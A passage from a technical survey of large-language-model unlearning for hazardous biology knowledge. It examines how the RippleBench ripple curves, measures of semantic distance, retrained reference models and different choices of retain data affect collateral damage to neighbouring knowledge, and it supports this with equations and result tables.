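Testing only one neighbouring topic can mislead, so researchers can test many at different distances from the removed knowledge. *PreUnlearn* (2026) uses three layers: the forget set, unseen passages close to it in meaning, and passages from other fields. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026) instead plots damage against distance as a curve.

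Their definitions start with a single concept $c$, such as kidney stones. Let $\theta$ be the original model, $\theta'$ the unlearned one, and $U$ a measure of performance, here the share of questions about the concept that a model answers correctly. The knowledge-delta is the loss on that concept:

$$\Delta_U(\theta,\theta')(c) = U(\theta,c) - U(\theta',c)$$

A semantic distance $d(c,c')$ is any non-negative number that says how far apart two concepts are. It doesn't have to be symmetric. If $c$ is now the removed concept and $\mathcal{K}$ a collection of other concepts, the ripple effect at distance $x$ is the average loss on everything at that distance:

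$$\mathcal{R}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{c' \sim \mathcal{K}\,\mid\, d(c,c')=x}\big[\Delta_U(\theta,\theta')(c')\big]$$

Suppose a researcher removes a model's knowledge of gout, and kidney stones and rheumatoid arthritis are equally distant from gout. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60% on kidney stones and from 70% to 60% on arthritis, the curve's height at that distance is the average drop, 15 points. Most people would want the curve to be high near the removed topic and low far away. Rinberg and colleagues deliberately don't specify its shape in between, because that depends on the use.

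They built the test for WMDP's biology questions in four steps:

1. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, names the Wikipedia-style topic that each WMDP question tests.
2. A search program finds the 1,000 Wikipedia articles closest to that topic.
3. Claude Sonnet 4 extracts the main facts from each article and writes five multiple-choice questions about them.
4. The original and unlearned models answer the questions, and the researchers average the losses at each distance.

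The 1,273 WMDP questions produced 584 topics and 352,961 different new questions. Each of the 999 distances has at least about 2,600 questions, so sampling error is much less of a problem than with MMLU's subjects.

An article can be the third closest to one removed topic and the four-hundredth closest to another, and the benchmark then includes its questions in the curve at both distances. The average question appears nearly eight times. Some of the apparent damage at long distances may therefore come from articles that are very close to a different removed topic. Rinberg and colleagues mention that each article could instead be counted only at its smallest distance. I think that would be the better default, at least for testing the claim that damage reaches distant topics.

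### What the curves show

Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, using models that another group had unlearned and published. The original model did well at every distance from the removed topics. Every unlearned model did worst near those topics, and nearly all improved with distance. ELM's accuracy rose smoothly. RR and PB&J, another method that works on activations, stayed close to the original model on distant topics. Gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent with training on retain text, caused large accuracy losses at all distances. So did TAR, which trains a model to resist later fine-tuning.

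The group that published the models had tested them on MMLU and reported only small losses. The curves show differences that those scores concealed.

Collateral damage also changes during training. Across the eight published snapshots for each method, RMU's accuracy fell steadily, while ELM's dropped early and then partly recovered. Two teams that stopped the same method at different points could therefore report different collateral damage, even if both reached a low score near the target.

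Rinberg and colleagues conclude that the shape of the curve depends mostly on the method and little on the model, because the curves were nearly identical across four model families (Llama 3, Mistral, Zephyr and Yi). But ELM was the only method they ran on all four, and they ran RMU only on Llama and Zephyr. Zephyr-7B is also a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, so similar curves for those two are to be expected.

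By contrast, *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) measured changes inside the model for 12 methods and four models, and found that the pattern of damage varied with the model and the benchmark as well as the method. The experiment that trained six small models to store biology more or less separately also found large differences between models under the same method. These results may be compatible with RippleBench's. RippleBench tested models that developers had trained in ordinary ways on broadly similar text, so those models may all connect virology with the rest of biology to about the same degree. A developer who trained a model differently couldn't rely on RippleBench's curves.

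### Narrow forgetting or easier questions

In RippleBench, the unlearned models did much worse on the original WMDP questions than on new questions about the articles nearest to the target. Rinberg and colleagues call this the "bomb-next-door" gap. They infer that unlearning suppresses particular phrasings and leaves most of the surrounding knowledge in place, so a low WMDP score may give false reassurance.

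That would be an important finding, but the comparison changes several things at once. Experts wrote WMDP's questions using research papers, while a language model wrote the new ones using Wikipedia. If the new questions are easier, a model could answer many of them even if it had lost the same specialist knowledge in both cases.

The first step of the pipeline makes this likely. Given a specialist's question about how a gout drug acts on one type of white blood cell, Claude would label it "gout" or perhaps the drug's name, and then write new questions from the whole article. One might be about which joint gout usually affects first, which keeps the topic but loses the detail that made the original question difficult.

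Rinberg and colleagues argue that their human checks rule out a fault in the benchmark. They collected more than 5,200 responses from 61 online workers in four experiments. One set of questions came from the WMDP version of RippleBench, and the other from a parallel version about familiar topics such as photosynthesis. On the WMDP set:

- When one of two topics was very close to the base topic and the other distant, workers picked the closer one 85% to 97% of the time. When both were distant, they did no better than chance.
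- Workers answered 75.8% of questions correctly when they could see the extracted facts, and 47.6% when they couldn't. The difference was about the same at every distance.
- They matched 85.2% of article excerpts to the right topic out of four.
- A majority vote matched 99.5% of questions to the right topic.

The second experiment shows that the new questions don't get easier or harder with distance, which supports the shape of the curve. It doesn't explain the gap, because the workers didn't answer the original WMDP questions for comparison. They saw only questions that Claude had rated as easy. Without the facts, they got almost half of these right and chose "I don't know" about a quarter of the time, so they were right about two-thirds of the time when they answered. At least some of the questions clearly don't need specialist knowledge.

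The answer key is also unbalanced. The correct answer is C in 44.1% of the new questions, B in 37.6%, A in 10.2% and D in 8.1%. A damaged model that always answered C would score 44.1%, and one that always answered D would score 8.1%, though both would score 25% on a balanced test. Rinberg and colleagues note that absolute scores need care for this reason, but say that the imbalance doesn't affect the difference between the original and unlearned models. This is true only if unlearning doesn't change the model's preference for particular letters. Shuffling the options would remove the problem.

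The gap also depends on how the graph measures distance. It is much smaller with embedding similarity than with an article's position in the search results.

There is also direct evidence that forgetting extends beyond the WMDP questions. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score almost to chance on MMLU's virology questions, which come from neither WMDP nor its forget corpus. If RMU had suppressed only particular phrasings, the model should have kept answering these questions correctly. The usual WMDP procedure trains on articles, so a method has no exact test items to suppress, but it can still suppress vocabulary that the articles share with the questions.

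Ataee and Triantafillou provide a different kind of test. They compare the forget corpus with text from the same field that the model should keep, and with WikiText. For each corpus $C$, they estimate how sensitive the prediction loss $\mathcal{L}$ is to each parameter $\theta_i$, and then how much unlearning changes that sensitivity:

$$\hat F_i(C;\theta) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x;\theta)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2, \qquad \Delta(C) = \frac{\lVert \hat F(C;\theta)-\hat F(C;\theta')\rVert}{\lVert \hat F(C;\theta)\rVert}\times 100\%$$

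The adjacency gap is $\Delta$ on the forget corpus minus $\Delta$ on the neighbouring text. A precise method should produce a large gap. RMU changed Llama 3.1 8B's sensitivity by 7.05% on the forget corpus, 6.04% on neighbouring text and 0.24% on WikiText. The gap is about one percentage point, which is smaller than the margin of error on the neighbouring figure alone. Adaptive RMU, a later variant, changed sensitivity slightly more on the neighbouring text than on the forget corpus.

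Ataee and Triantafillou acknowledge that a change in sensitivity doesn't prove that knowledge was lost, but they also measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens a model's prediction is spread over at each step. RMU multiplied perplexity by about 10,000 on the forget corpus and by about 100 on the neighbouring text. A hundredfold increase means the model can barely predict ordinary text from the field. Perplexity on WikiText didn't change, so an evaluation that used only WikiText would have missed the damage.

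Together, these results make it unlikely that RMU's forgetting is as narrow as the gap suggests. Easier questions probably explain much of the gap, but perhaps not all of it. It is less clear whether the same is true of other methods, because the MMLU scores and perplexities here cover only CUT, RMU and RMU's variant.

Researchers could settle this by giving both sets of questions to the *Deep Ignorance* models trained without the flagged biology text. If those models also did much better on the Wikipedia questions than on WMDP's, the gap would come from the questions. Researchers could also write new expert questions about the neighbouring topics and keep those that the original model answers about as accurately as WMDP's.

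### Ways to measure distance

The shape of a ripple curve depends on how nearness is defined. Rinberg and colleagues mainly use embedding similarity. A separate model converts every Wikipedia article into a list of numbers, and the cosine of the angle between two lists measures how alike the articles are. The scale is absolute, so a value of 0.8 means roughly the same closeness for one topic as for another. However, the scores depend on the model used to compute them, and texts can score as similar because they share words.

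They also report results by retrieval rank, an article's position in the search results. Rank is easy to interpret at short range, but its meaning depends on how many articles Wikipedia has on the subject. The 400th article from influenza may still be about influenza-like viruses, while the 50th from the Hadza, a people in Tanzania, may be off the subject. Rank also exaggerates small differences near the target, because the first and tenth articles can have almost the same similarity to it.

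Neighbour rank isn't symmetric. An article on a rare enzyme disorder might have gout as its nearest neighbour, while hundreds of other articles are closer to gout than the disorder is. A damage curve centred on gout would then place the disorder far away, even though most of the model's knowledge of the disorder may involve gout.

Both measures can be misleading when a name has several meanings. One of the removed topics is a wartime herbicide that shares its name with a music album, and the search returned the album as the closest article. Wikipedia's uneven, Western-centred coverage also affects which articles appear as neighbours.

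The workers agreed with the ranking when one topic was very close and the other distant, but not when both were distant. Grouping the ranks into about six bands of distance is therefore easier to defend than treating them as 999 separate steps. For influenza B, ranks up to about 10 cover other kinds of influenza, ranks from 250 to 500 cover subjects such as herd immunity and DNA sequencing, and topics beyond 500 are essentially unrelated.

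A third measure counts the links between two topics in a graph. In RWKU, for example, neighbours are one link away from the celebrity to be forgotten. Readers can see why two topics are close, which they can't do with embeddings. But popular pages make unrelated topics look close. A painter and a cheese may be two links apart because both pages link to France. A graph can also miss associations the model has learned. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of two researchers whose names often appear together in the training text. An unlearning method might suppress both, even if their work has nothing in common and no link connects them.

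Unlike the measures above, *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) uses the model that is losing the knowledge, measuring the distance between its internal representations of the retain examples and the forget set. After unlearning, the wording of the model's answers changed more on retain examples closer to the forget set. *GONE* reports a similar relation using cosine similarity between the model's internal representations of questions. The gradient similarity that predicted forgetting in the Enron emails is also computed from the model being unlearned.

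Internal distance, measured between the model's activations on different texts, is probably the best choice for predicting damage, but using it to report damage is partly circular. RMU disrupts activations on forget text, so it also harms performance on text with similar activations. A smooth curve of damage against internal distance would confirm how the method works, but a hospital could not use it to find out which medical subjects the model has lost. External measures are better for that purpose because they refer to topics that people recognise. It would be useful to report both and look for topics that seem distant to a person but are close in the model's activations, since nobody would think to test for damage there.

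No distance measure shows whether one topic depends on another. Purine metabolism and an unrelated joint disease might be equally close to gout, but only purines are needed to understand gout properly. If an experiment removes knowledge of gout, some loss of knowledge about purine metabolism may be hard to avoid, but knowledge of the other disease should survive.

### Damage that a retrained model would share

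The ripple curve compares an unlearned model with the original. It therefore combines two kinds of loss, which a retrained reference could separate. If $\theta_{\text{ret}}$ is the reference, then

$$U(\theta)-U(\theta') = \underbrace{U(\theta)-U(\theta_{\text{ret}})}_{\text{unavoidable}} + \underbrace{U(\theta_{\text{ret}})-U(\theta')}_{\text{avoidable}}$$

The unavoidable part of the loss is what a model would get wrong because it never saw the deleted data. The rest comes from the unlearning method. Suppose a model trained without the WMDP forget corpus scored 45% on MMLU's virology questions. Of the 29.5 points Zephyr-7B lost under CUT, 7.4 would be unavoidable and 22.1 avoidable. If that model scored 25% instead, nearly all of the loss would be unavoidable.

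In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) measured the avoidable part directly, though only for image classifiers, which take little compute to retrain. They trained a model on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, then removed half of the couch pictures from its training data. The table compares several methods with retraining. Influence unlearning estimates how the deleted pictures affected the model's parameters and tries to undo that effect.

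| Model | All retained images | Retained couches | All test images | Test couches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 99.9% | 99.7% | 72.1% | 49.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6% | 66.6% | 69.6% | 31.0% |
| Influence unlearning | 99.6% | 74.6% | 71.5% | 32.0% |
| Further training on retained images | 94.1% | 95.2% | 67.6% | 58.6% |
| Local teacher | 99.4% | 97.4% | 70.8% | 43.0% |

Influence unlearning scores almost the same as retraining overall, but 25 points worse on the couches it was supposed to keep. Couches are only one class in a hundred, so this loss barely changes the average, just as a loss in virology barely changes the MMLU average.

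Comparison with the retrained model can also reveal too little forgetting. After further training on the retained images, the model recognised more test couches than the retrained model did, which suggests that it still benefits from the couches it should have forgotten. If it were compared only with the original model, this might look like low damage.

When Dolgova and Stich sorted images by their similarity to the deleted ones, the difference from retraining was largest for the most similar images. They explain this with a simple case: linear regression, in which a model predicts $y$ from a list of features $x$ as $x^\top\theta$, and gradient ascent on one deleted example $x_f$. Each step moves the parameters only in the direction of $x_f$ and makes the error on $x_f$ larger. If the original error is $e_f$ and the step size $\eta$, the prediction for another example $x_q$ changes after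 $T$ steps by

$$\frac{\langle x_q,x_f\rangle}{\lVert x_f\rVert^2}\Big[(1+2\eta\lVert x_f\rVert^2)^T-1\Big]e_f$$

Everything except $\langle x_q,x_f\rangle$ is the same for every $x_q$. An example with no overlap with $x_f$ doesn't change at all. The expected extra squared error, compared with retraining, is approximately

$$c\,\sigma^2\,\langle x_q,x_f\rangle^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the data and $c$ depends on the deleted example and the training settings, but not on $x_q$. An example four times as similar to the deleted one therefore suffers sixteen times the extra error. Language models are far from linear, so the square shouldn't be taken literally, but the calculation shows how damage can concentrate nearby even when the method has no information about neighbours.

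A second result concerns methods that assign random labels to the deleted examples while continuing to train on the retained ones. In a simplified setting, training on all the retained examples restores the model's agreement, on those examples, with a model retrained without the deleted ones. It doesn't guarantee agreement on new examples that resemble the deleted ones. A team that tests on its own retain corpus could therefore find no damage even though the model fails on new material similar to what was deleted. TOFU's original design has this weakness.

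Dolgova and Stich replace the random labels for deleted examples with predictions from a small "local teacher" trained on the retained images most similar to the deleted ones. On retained couches, this method scored 97.4%, much closer to the 99.7% from retraining, though it still lost 6.6 points on test couches. These results suggest that much of the damage near a removed topic is avoidable, at least for images.

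The avoidable share of the damage is harder to estimate for hazardous knowledge. A partly deleted class of couches has a clear label and many near-identical members, while virology overlaps with other fields at every level of detail. Researchers could run the RippleBench questions on the unfiltered and filtered *Deep Ignorance* models to estimate the unavoidable loss at each distance. They could then apply unlearning to the unfiltered model and measure how much more it loses than the filtered one. The filter also removed a lot of benign text, so the estimate of unavoidable loss would be too high, and any loss beyond it would probably be avoidable.

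## Choosing retain data: the same field or general text

If much of the damage near a removed topic is avoidable, training on retain text from the same field might reduce it. Li and colleagues prepared such text for WMDP but used WikiText instead, because their method worked better when the retain text clearly differed in content from the forget text. They also thought that similar text might make the model relearn what it was supposed to lose. They released their biology and computing retain corpora for other researchers to try.

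Li and colleagues also acknowledge that, with only WikiText as retain data, RMU can't precisely separate the knowledge to remove from the knowledge to keep. This may be why it destroyed so much knowledge of virology. They hope that future methods will use the same-field corpora to unlearn more precisely. Retain text from the same field might therefore weaken forgetting, make it more precise, or do both.

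### What the unused corpora contain

The biology retain corpus consists of PubMed papers from across general biology. Li and colleagues left out every paper in the forget corpus and any paper that matched keywords for the benchmark's hazardous topics. For computing, they searched GitHub for passages on six ordinary subjects, such as databases, operating systems and web development. They describe no check on these passages similar to the grading of the forget passages.

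Neither corpus is very close to the hazardous material. The keyword rule probably discards most papers on viral vectors, including those on gene therapy, because viral vectors are one of the benchmark's topics. Passages about databases won't do much to protect knowledge of introductory computer security. If RMU had used these corpora, it might have preserved knowledge of college biology but still damaged knowledge of virology.

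Li and colleagues give no figures for their comparison with WikiText. The fine-tuning that restored a CUT model's cybersecurity score offers some indirect support for the worry about relearning, if the fine-tuning text was indeed the retain corpus. But that experiment trained the model to predict the text, whereas RMU's retain loss only holds activations at their original values, so it can't teach the model anything new. The danger with RMU is instead that the retain loss stops the forget loss from working.

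### Text that is in both corpora

A short calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a passage appears equally often in the forget and retain corpora, or that each corpus has a passage that the model represents identically. At one token, let $h_0$ be the original activation, $h$ the updated one, and $c\,\mathbf{u}$ the point towards which RMU moves forget text. The combined loss at that token is

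$$\lVert h - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert h - h_0\rVert^2$$

The loss is lowest where its derivative is zero, so

$$(h - c\,\mathbf{u}) + \alpha\,(h - h_0) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad h - h_0 = \frac{c\,\mathbf{u} - h_0}{1+\alpha}$$

The forget loss alone would shift the activation by the full $c\,\mathbf{u} - h_0$. With both losses, the activation moves only $1/(1+\alpha)$ of that distance. CUT has a different target, but its two losses are also squared distances, so the fraction is the same.

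In CUT, Li and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 7 for Yi-34B and 5,000 for Zephyr-7B. The activations for a passage in both the forget and retain sets would therefore move 12.5% of the intended distance in Yi-34B and 0.02% in Zephyr-7B. With the later RMU settings of 350 and 1,200, they would move 0.3% and 0.08%, respectively.

If the passage makes up a share $p_f$ of the forget corpus and $p_r$ of the retain corpus, it moves a fraction $p_f/(p_f + \alpha p_r)$ of the way. With $\alpha$ at 5,000, it would have to be 5,000 times as common in the forget corpus as in the retain corpus to move halfway. A few hazardous passages in a retain corpus could therefore prevent much of the forgetting.

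The calculation assumes that training reaches the minimum and that each activation can move independently. RMU trains only briefly, and in a real network the same parameters process every token, so the exact fractions shouldn't be taken literally. The effect can also be useful. If a sentence about statistics in a virology paper resembles sentences in WikiText, the retain loss protects it even though it is in the forget corpus.

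### Text that is merely similar

Similar texts don't have to conflict in this way. Suppose that a feature vector describes each text, and that the shift in activations is a linear function of that vector. Let the forget text and a benign neighbour have vectors of length one, with cosine similarity $s$. If the retain corpus contains only text unrelated to either, the smallest parameter change that shifts the forget text's activations by the full distance also shifts the neighbour's by a fraction $s$ of that distance, or 90% of it at a similarity of 0.9.

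If the retain corpus includes the neighbour, training can in principle move the forget text by the full distance and leave the neighbour where it was. But the parameters must change more, by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-s^2}}$$

This is 2.3 at a similarity of 0.9 and 7.1 at 0.99. At exactly 1, the model can't distinguish the texts, so no parameter change is large enough and the compromise calculated above applies.

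In this simplified picture, same-field retain text is useful as long as the model represents it differently from the hazard. But it also makes the task harder, because a larger change needs more training and may disturb other knowledge. A short run with same-field text could therefore forget less than one with WikiText, even if the two corpora share no hazardous content. In the Challenger experiment, gradient ascent and NPO could use such extra information, but RMU couldn't.

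### Which neighbours protect a language model

The most direct comparison of retain sets comes from Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta (2026), in *Standard vs. Modular Sampling*. They tried to make Llama 3.1 8B forget 98 question-answer pairs about 20 little-known people from Wikipedia. They distinguish two kinds of neighbour:

- Direct neighbours are things linked from the person's Wikipedia page, such as the city of birth.
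- Indirect neighbours are other people in the same profession. A larger Llama model suggested the names.

For gout, uric acid would be a direct neighbour and rheumatoid arthritis an indirect one. WMDP's biology retain corpus probably contains more indirect neighbours than direct ones, because the keyword rule removes papers that mention the hazardous topics.

The researchers first fine-tuned the model on all the questions, including the final test questions. They then ran unlearning with gradient difference, NPO and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to prefer answers such as "I don't know".

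In each table entry, the first number measures forgetting and the second measures performance on test questions about general knowledge and both kinds of neighbour. Higher is better for both. Before unlearning, the scores were 0.30 and 0.73. Every retain set also included 293 general pairs.

| Retain set | Total retain pairs | Gradient difference | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct neighbours | 657 | 0.96 / 0.34 | 0.71 / 0.69 | 0.57 / 0.76 |
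| Indirect neighbours | 1,437 | 0.89 / 0.65 | 0.60 / 0.78 | 0.71 / 0.77 |
| Equal numbers of each | about 1,000 | 0.97 / 0.55 | 0.61 / 0.74 | 0.57 / 0.79 |
| Everything | 1,801 | 0.97 / 0.65 | 0.63 / 0.78 | 0.70 / 0.80 |

Bushipaka and colleagues recommend using diverse neighbours instead of a single kind. The full set matches or beats the indirect set on retention with every method, but the balanced set doesn't do so consistently. The sets also differ in size. The researchers repeated the forget pairs until every retain pair had a partner, so a larger retain set also meant more training on the forget pairs. Indirect neighbours may have done better than direct ones partly because the indirect set had more than twice as much data. Separating the effect of neighbour type from the effect of size would require retain sets of equal size and equally long training.

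The experiment provides little evidence about damage to general knowledge because the model scored only 12.4% on the general test before unlearning. The paper calls this test MMLU but cites MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten options per question, on which guessing scores about 10%.

### Similar topic or similar sentence

Neighbours can also resemble the forget data in form. Chang and Lee (2025) studied this in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?* According to Bushipaka and colleagues' summary, performance drops most on retain questions with the same sentence structure as the forget questions. A model made to forget the answer to "When was Benedetto Varchi born?" may also do worse on "When was Donald Trump born?", although the two men have almost nothing in common.

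If the forget set is made of questions, training a model not to answer one about a birth date could easily make it less willing to answer similarly worded questions about unrelated people. The remedy would be to add such questions to the retain set, but a search for related topics would not find them.

Bushipaka and colleagues couldn't build a separate set of such questions because their starting data already had a fixed structure. Instead, they wrote new questions in a form similar to the forget questions. The average similarity was 40%, measured by the number of edits needed to turn one question into the other. Their results therefore don't show whether topic or form matters more.

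The same uncertainty affects WMDP's corpora. Its biology forget corpus contains research papers, and so does its unused retain corpus, while WikiText consists of encyclopedia articles. Replacing WikiText with the biology corpus therefore changes both the topic and the form. Researchers could separate these effects by comparing four retain corpora:

| | Biology | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers | papers on general biology | papers on geology |
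| Encyclopedia articles | articles on general biology | articles on geology |

If geology papers in the retain set protected the model's performance on virology about as well as biology papers did, much of the damage would come from the model's reaction to scientific prose. If only the biology papers helped, the topic would matter more than the style. Short exam-style questions would be a useful addition, because neither papers nor encyclopedia articles look like the MMLU questions that researchers use to measure the damage.

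### How often, and with what, the model sees retain data

A retain corpus can't help much if the model sees only a little of it. A common procedure draws one retain example for each forget example. With 98 forget pairs, four passes and eight pairs in each update, this gives about 49 updates. Bushipaka and colleagues compare this with cyclic sampling, which repeats the forget pairs until the model has seen all 1,801 retain pairs. That gives about 900 updates.

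One-to-one sampling produced almost no forgetting, with scores between 0.32 and 0.37. The simplest explanation is that training was too short, although the researchers call the method inefficient. When they ran DPO with random one-to-one sampling for 100 passes, the forgetting score reached 0.79 and the retention score 0.78, close to the best results from any other procedure with DPO. That run processed 9,800 pairs, while cyclic sampling processed about 7,200.

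Modular sampling, the paper's own proposal, changes which examples the model trains on together. Cyclic sampling might pair a question about Varchi with a retain question about someone else's birthplace. Modular sampling pairs it with a question about Florence, where he was born, or about another Italian historian. General questions are still paired at random.

Modular sampling helped most clearly with DPO, where forgetting rose from 0.70 to 0.82 and retention fell from 0.80 to 0.79. With NPO, both scores rose slightly. With gradient difference, retention rose from 0.65 to 0.70 but forgetting fell from 0.97 to 0.89, so modular sampling only traded some forgetting for better retention. Bushipaka and colleagues suspect that related pairs give the model a more consistent training signal, but acknowledge they haven't explained the result. Modular sampling would be harder to use for a hazardous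 field, because a paper on cell biology may be relevant to hundreds of forget passages.

Another option is to show the model the most vulnerable retain examples more often. *What Should LLMs Forget* does this with adaptive neighbourhood sampling. Before unlearning, the researchers rank all $N$ retain examples by their distance from the forget set in the model's internal representations. They then give an example with rank $r$ the sampling weight

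$$w = 1 + \beta \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{r}{\lceil \rho N\rceil}\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the share of examples that get extra weight and $\beta$ sets how much they get. Suppose there are 1,000 retain examples, $\rho$ is 0.2 and $\beta$ is 3. The nearest example then has a weight of almost 4 and the hundredth has 2.5. From the two-hundredth on, every example has a weight of 1. The distances hardly changed during training, by 1.1% on average, so one measurement at the start was enough.

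The researchers tested weighted sampling on RWKU's celebrities as the last component of a larger reinforcement learning method, which rewards or penalises parts of the model's own answers. The table compares the method with and without weighted sampling for two training algorithms, PPO and GRPO. Lower scores are better in the two forget columns. The overall forget score is an average that includes the score under attack, where prompts are designed to trick the model into revealing the knowledge.

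| Version | Forget, overall | Forget, under attack | Neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 76.9 | 74.7 | 87.6 |
| PPO, equal weights | 24.0 | 26.8 | 61.6 |
| PPO, nearby examples weighted | 23.7 | 32.5 | 67.7 |
| GRPO, equal weights | 22.1 | 31.5 | 65.3 |
| GRPO, nearby examples weighted | 22.6 | 34.0 | 71.1 |

Weighted sampling preserved about six points of knowledge about neighbours with both algorithms and barely worsened the overall forget score. This is good evidence that the distribution of retain data matters, since the retain examples were the same. But the attacks also recovered 5.7 and 2.5 points more knowledge with the two algorithms. Training on close neighbours may have kept some indirect routes to the forgotten facts open, though differences this small could also be noise.

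The rule can preserve hazardous knowledge, because the retain examples closest to the forget corpus are also the most likely to contain hazardous content by mistake. With RMU's losses, giving such a passage a weight of 4 would have the same effect on it as multiplying $\alpha$ by 4. At $\alpha = 7$, its activations would then move 1/29 of the intended distance instead of 1/8. Developers would need to check the nearest examples before giving them more weight.

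### Using retain text as a destination

RMU's retain loss protects benign text, but its forget loss pushes the activations of hazardous text in an arbitrary direction. Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *RA²* that this choice of direction causes some of the damage to nearby harmless knowledge. If something in a harmless question triggers the same shift, the activations move outside the range that later layers normally process, and the model can fail to answer correctly.

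In one example, the researchers asked an RMU model which pigment makes plants green, and it answered correctly. When they put a short introduction with terms such as "biosecurity" before the same question, it answered "This is a saaaa".

Their method, retain-anchored attraction (RA²), moves forget text towards activations that the model already uses for retain text:

1. It collects activations from retain text at one layer and chooses a set of widely spaced ones as anchors, $r_1,\dots,r_m$.
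2. For each forget token with activation $h$, it finds the few nearest anchors and gives the closer ones more weight.
3. It trains the model to bring $h$ into line with those anchors by minimising

$$\sum_j a_j(h)\,\big(1-\cos(h, r_j)\big), \qquad a_j(h) \propto e^{-d(h,r_j)/\tau}$$

4. At a higher layer, it holds the activations on retain text at their original values, as RMU does.

Here $d$ is the cosine distance and $\tau$ controls how strongly the nearest anchor dominates. Training keeps updating the anchors on new retain text, but never on forget text.

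Ling and colleagues compared methods at similar levels of forgetting on WMDP. They used ordinary MMLU questions and three versions that kept the correct answer but added something related to the hazard to the prompt. RMU-LAT is a variant of RMU with adversarial training on the activations.

| Method | Ordinary MMLU | Hazard-related term in the question | WMDP question placed first | Hazard-related cue placed first |
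|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 56.4% | 51.5% | 29.4% | 50.0% |
| RMU-LAT | 57.5% | 46.5% | 24.6% | 42.2% |
| RA² | 56.6% | 55.7% | 43.0% | 56.2% |

All three methods score almost the same on ordinary MMLU. When a WMDP question comes first, the RMU model falls nearly to chance and RMU-LAT falls slightly below it. RA² loses 13.6 points, half as many as RMU.

These results support the idea that the destination matters, but they don't show that a model unlearned with RA² retains knowledge of virology. The MMLU questions can be about history or law, so a model could be unaffected by a hazardous introduction and still have lost all its knowledge of the surrounding field.

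RA² also makes the choice of retain text more important. If the anchors came from WikiText, the activations for a sentence about a virus would move towards those for some encyclopedia article. If they came from general biology, the nearest anchors would probably be closer to the original activations, so the change would be smaller, but more of the hazardous knowledge might survive. If the retain corpus contained a hazardous passage, one of that passage's own activations could become an anchor. The forget loss would then keep the passage's activations close to their original values, so the conflict would exist even without a retain loss.

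### Evidence from image classifiers

Image experiments can separate near and distant retain data more cleanly because the classes have labels. In *Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to sort CIFAR-100 images into 20 groups, such as fish. The model then had to stop recognising aquarium fish as fish. The adjacent retain set contained the other four kinds of fish, and the remote set contained the remaining 95 classes.

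Their method has two stages. The first raises the loss on aquarium fish while holding the loss on the remote classes constant. The second restores the adjacent classes. To check whether this order was necessary, the researchers also tried protecting both retain sets from the start. The table shows accuracy on new pictures. (The row labels in the paper's own table seem to be swapped, so the figures here follow its text.)

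| Procedure | Aquarium fish (to forget) | Other fish | Remote classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 90.0% | 80.0% | 85.3% |
| First stage, only remote classes protected | 0.0% | 0.0% | 84.7% |
| First stage, all retained classes protected | 5.0% | 72.8% | 84.1% |
| Both stages of the full method | 2.3% | 78.2% | 81.1% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that protecting the other fish too early impairs forgetting, but it does so by only five points and keeps the score on the other fish almost 73 points higher. The comparison is better evidence for including near-domain retain data at some stage than for leaving it out at first. Protecting only remote classes is the image equivalent of using only WikiText as retain data. Under that setup, the model recognised none of the new pictures of the fish it was supposed to keep, though its score on the remote classes hardly changed.

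The second stage also provides direct evidence of relearning. In one version, the researchers trained on the other fish while trying to keep the average loss on aquarium fish constant. They succeeded, but accuracy on new pictures of aquarium fish rose to 14.3%. The model could again recognise aquarium fish that resembled the other fish, while its loss on less similar ones rose, which kept the average constant.

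Their remedy is to penalise changes in the whole distribution of losses. They sort the losses before and after an update, $\bar a_1 \le \dots \le \bar a_N$ and $\bar b_1 \le \dots \le \bar b_N$, and compute the Wasserstein-2 distance,

$$W_2 = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\bar a_i - \bar b_i)^2}$$

If two pictures each have a loss of 5 and their losses change to 1 and 9, the average is still 5 but the distance is 4. The penalty therefore increases when the model starts to recognise one of the pictures again. The other fish also recovered less, reaching 78.2% with the penalty and 87.0% without it. Retain training could similarly bring back a few of the facts in an unlearned language model while its average WMDP score stays near chance.

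A developer doesn't need to sort the retain data perfectly. When Cheng and colleagues mislabelled a fifth of the adjacent pictures as remote, accuracy on the other fish fell by only about one point, though accuracy on new pictures of aquarium fish rose from 2.3% to 5.0%.

The conflict in these experiments partly results from the goal. A model retrained without aquarium fish still called 38.4% of the removed pictures fish, because they look like other fish. Reducing that figure to zero takes more than removing what the model knows about aquarium fish. The model has to learn that something that looks like a fish isn't one, which makes similar classes harder to classify correctly. A language model has a similar problem if its developer requires chance-level accuracy on questions that general biology could partly answer.

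One of the experiments used text, with a model that classifies sentences rather than generating them. The researchers trained it on data that labelled toxic sentences about LGBTQ people as normal, then tried to undo the effect of those labels while preserving accuracy on harmless sentences about the same group. On the training sentences, their method reduced the share of toxic sentences that the model called normal from 85.1% to 12.0%, and kept 88.9% accuracy on the harmless ones. Retraining without the mislabelled sentences did better on both, at 8.6% and 93.7%. At least in this case, the model could forget the wrong labels and still classify related harmless sentences accurately, and the unlearning method caused the remaining conflict between the two goals.

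### How the choice changes apparent entanglement

A researcher can make the same model look more or less entangled by changing the retain corpus and the retain questions.

| Retain corpus | Retain questions | Likely effect on apparent entanglement |
|---|---|---|
| General text | General subjects | Too low, because neither covers the neighbourhood of the hazard |
| General text | Same field as the hazard | Too high, because better retain text would prevent some of the damage |
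| Same field, without hazardous content | Same field and same source as the corpus | Too low, because the model has practised on similar material |
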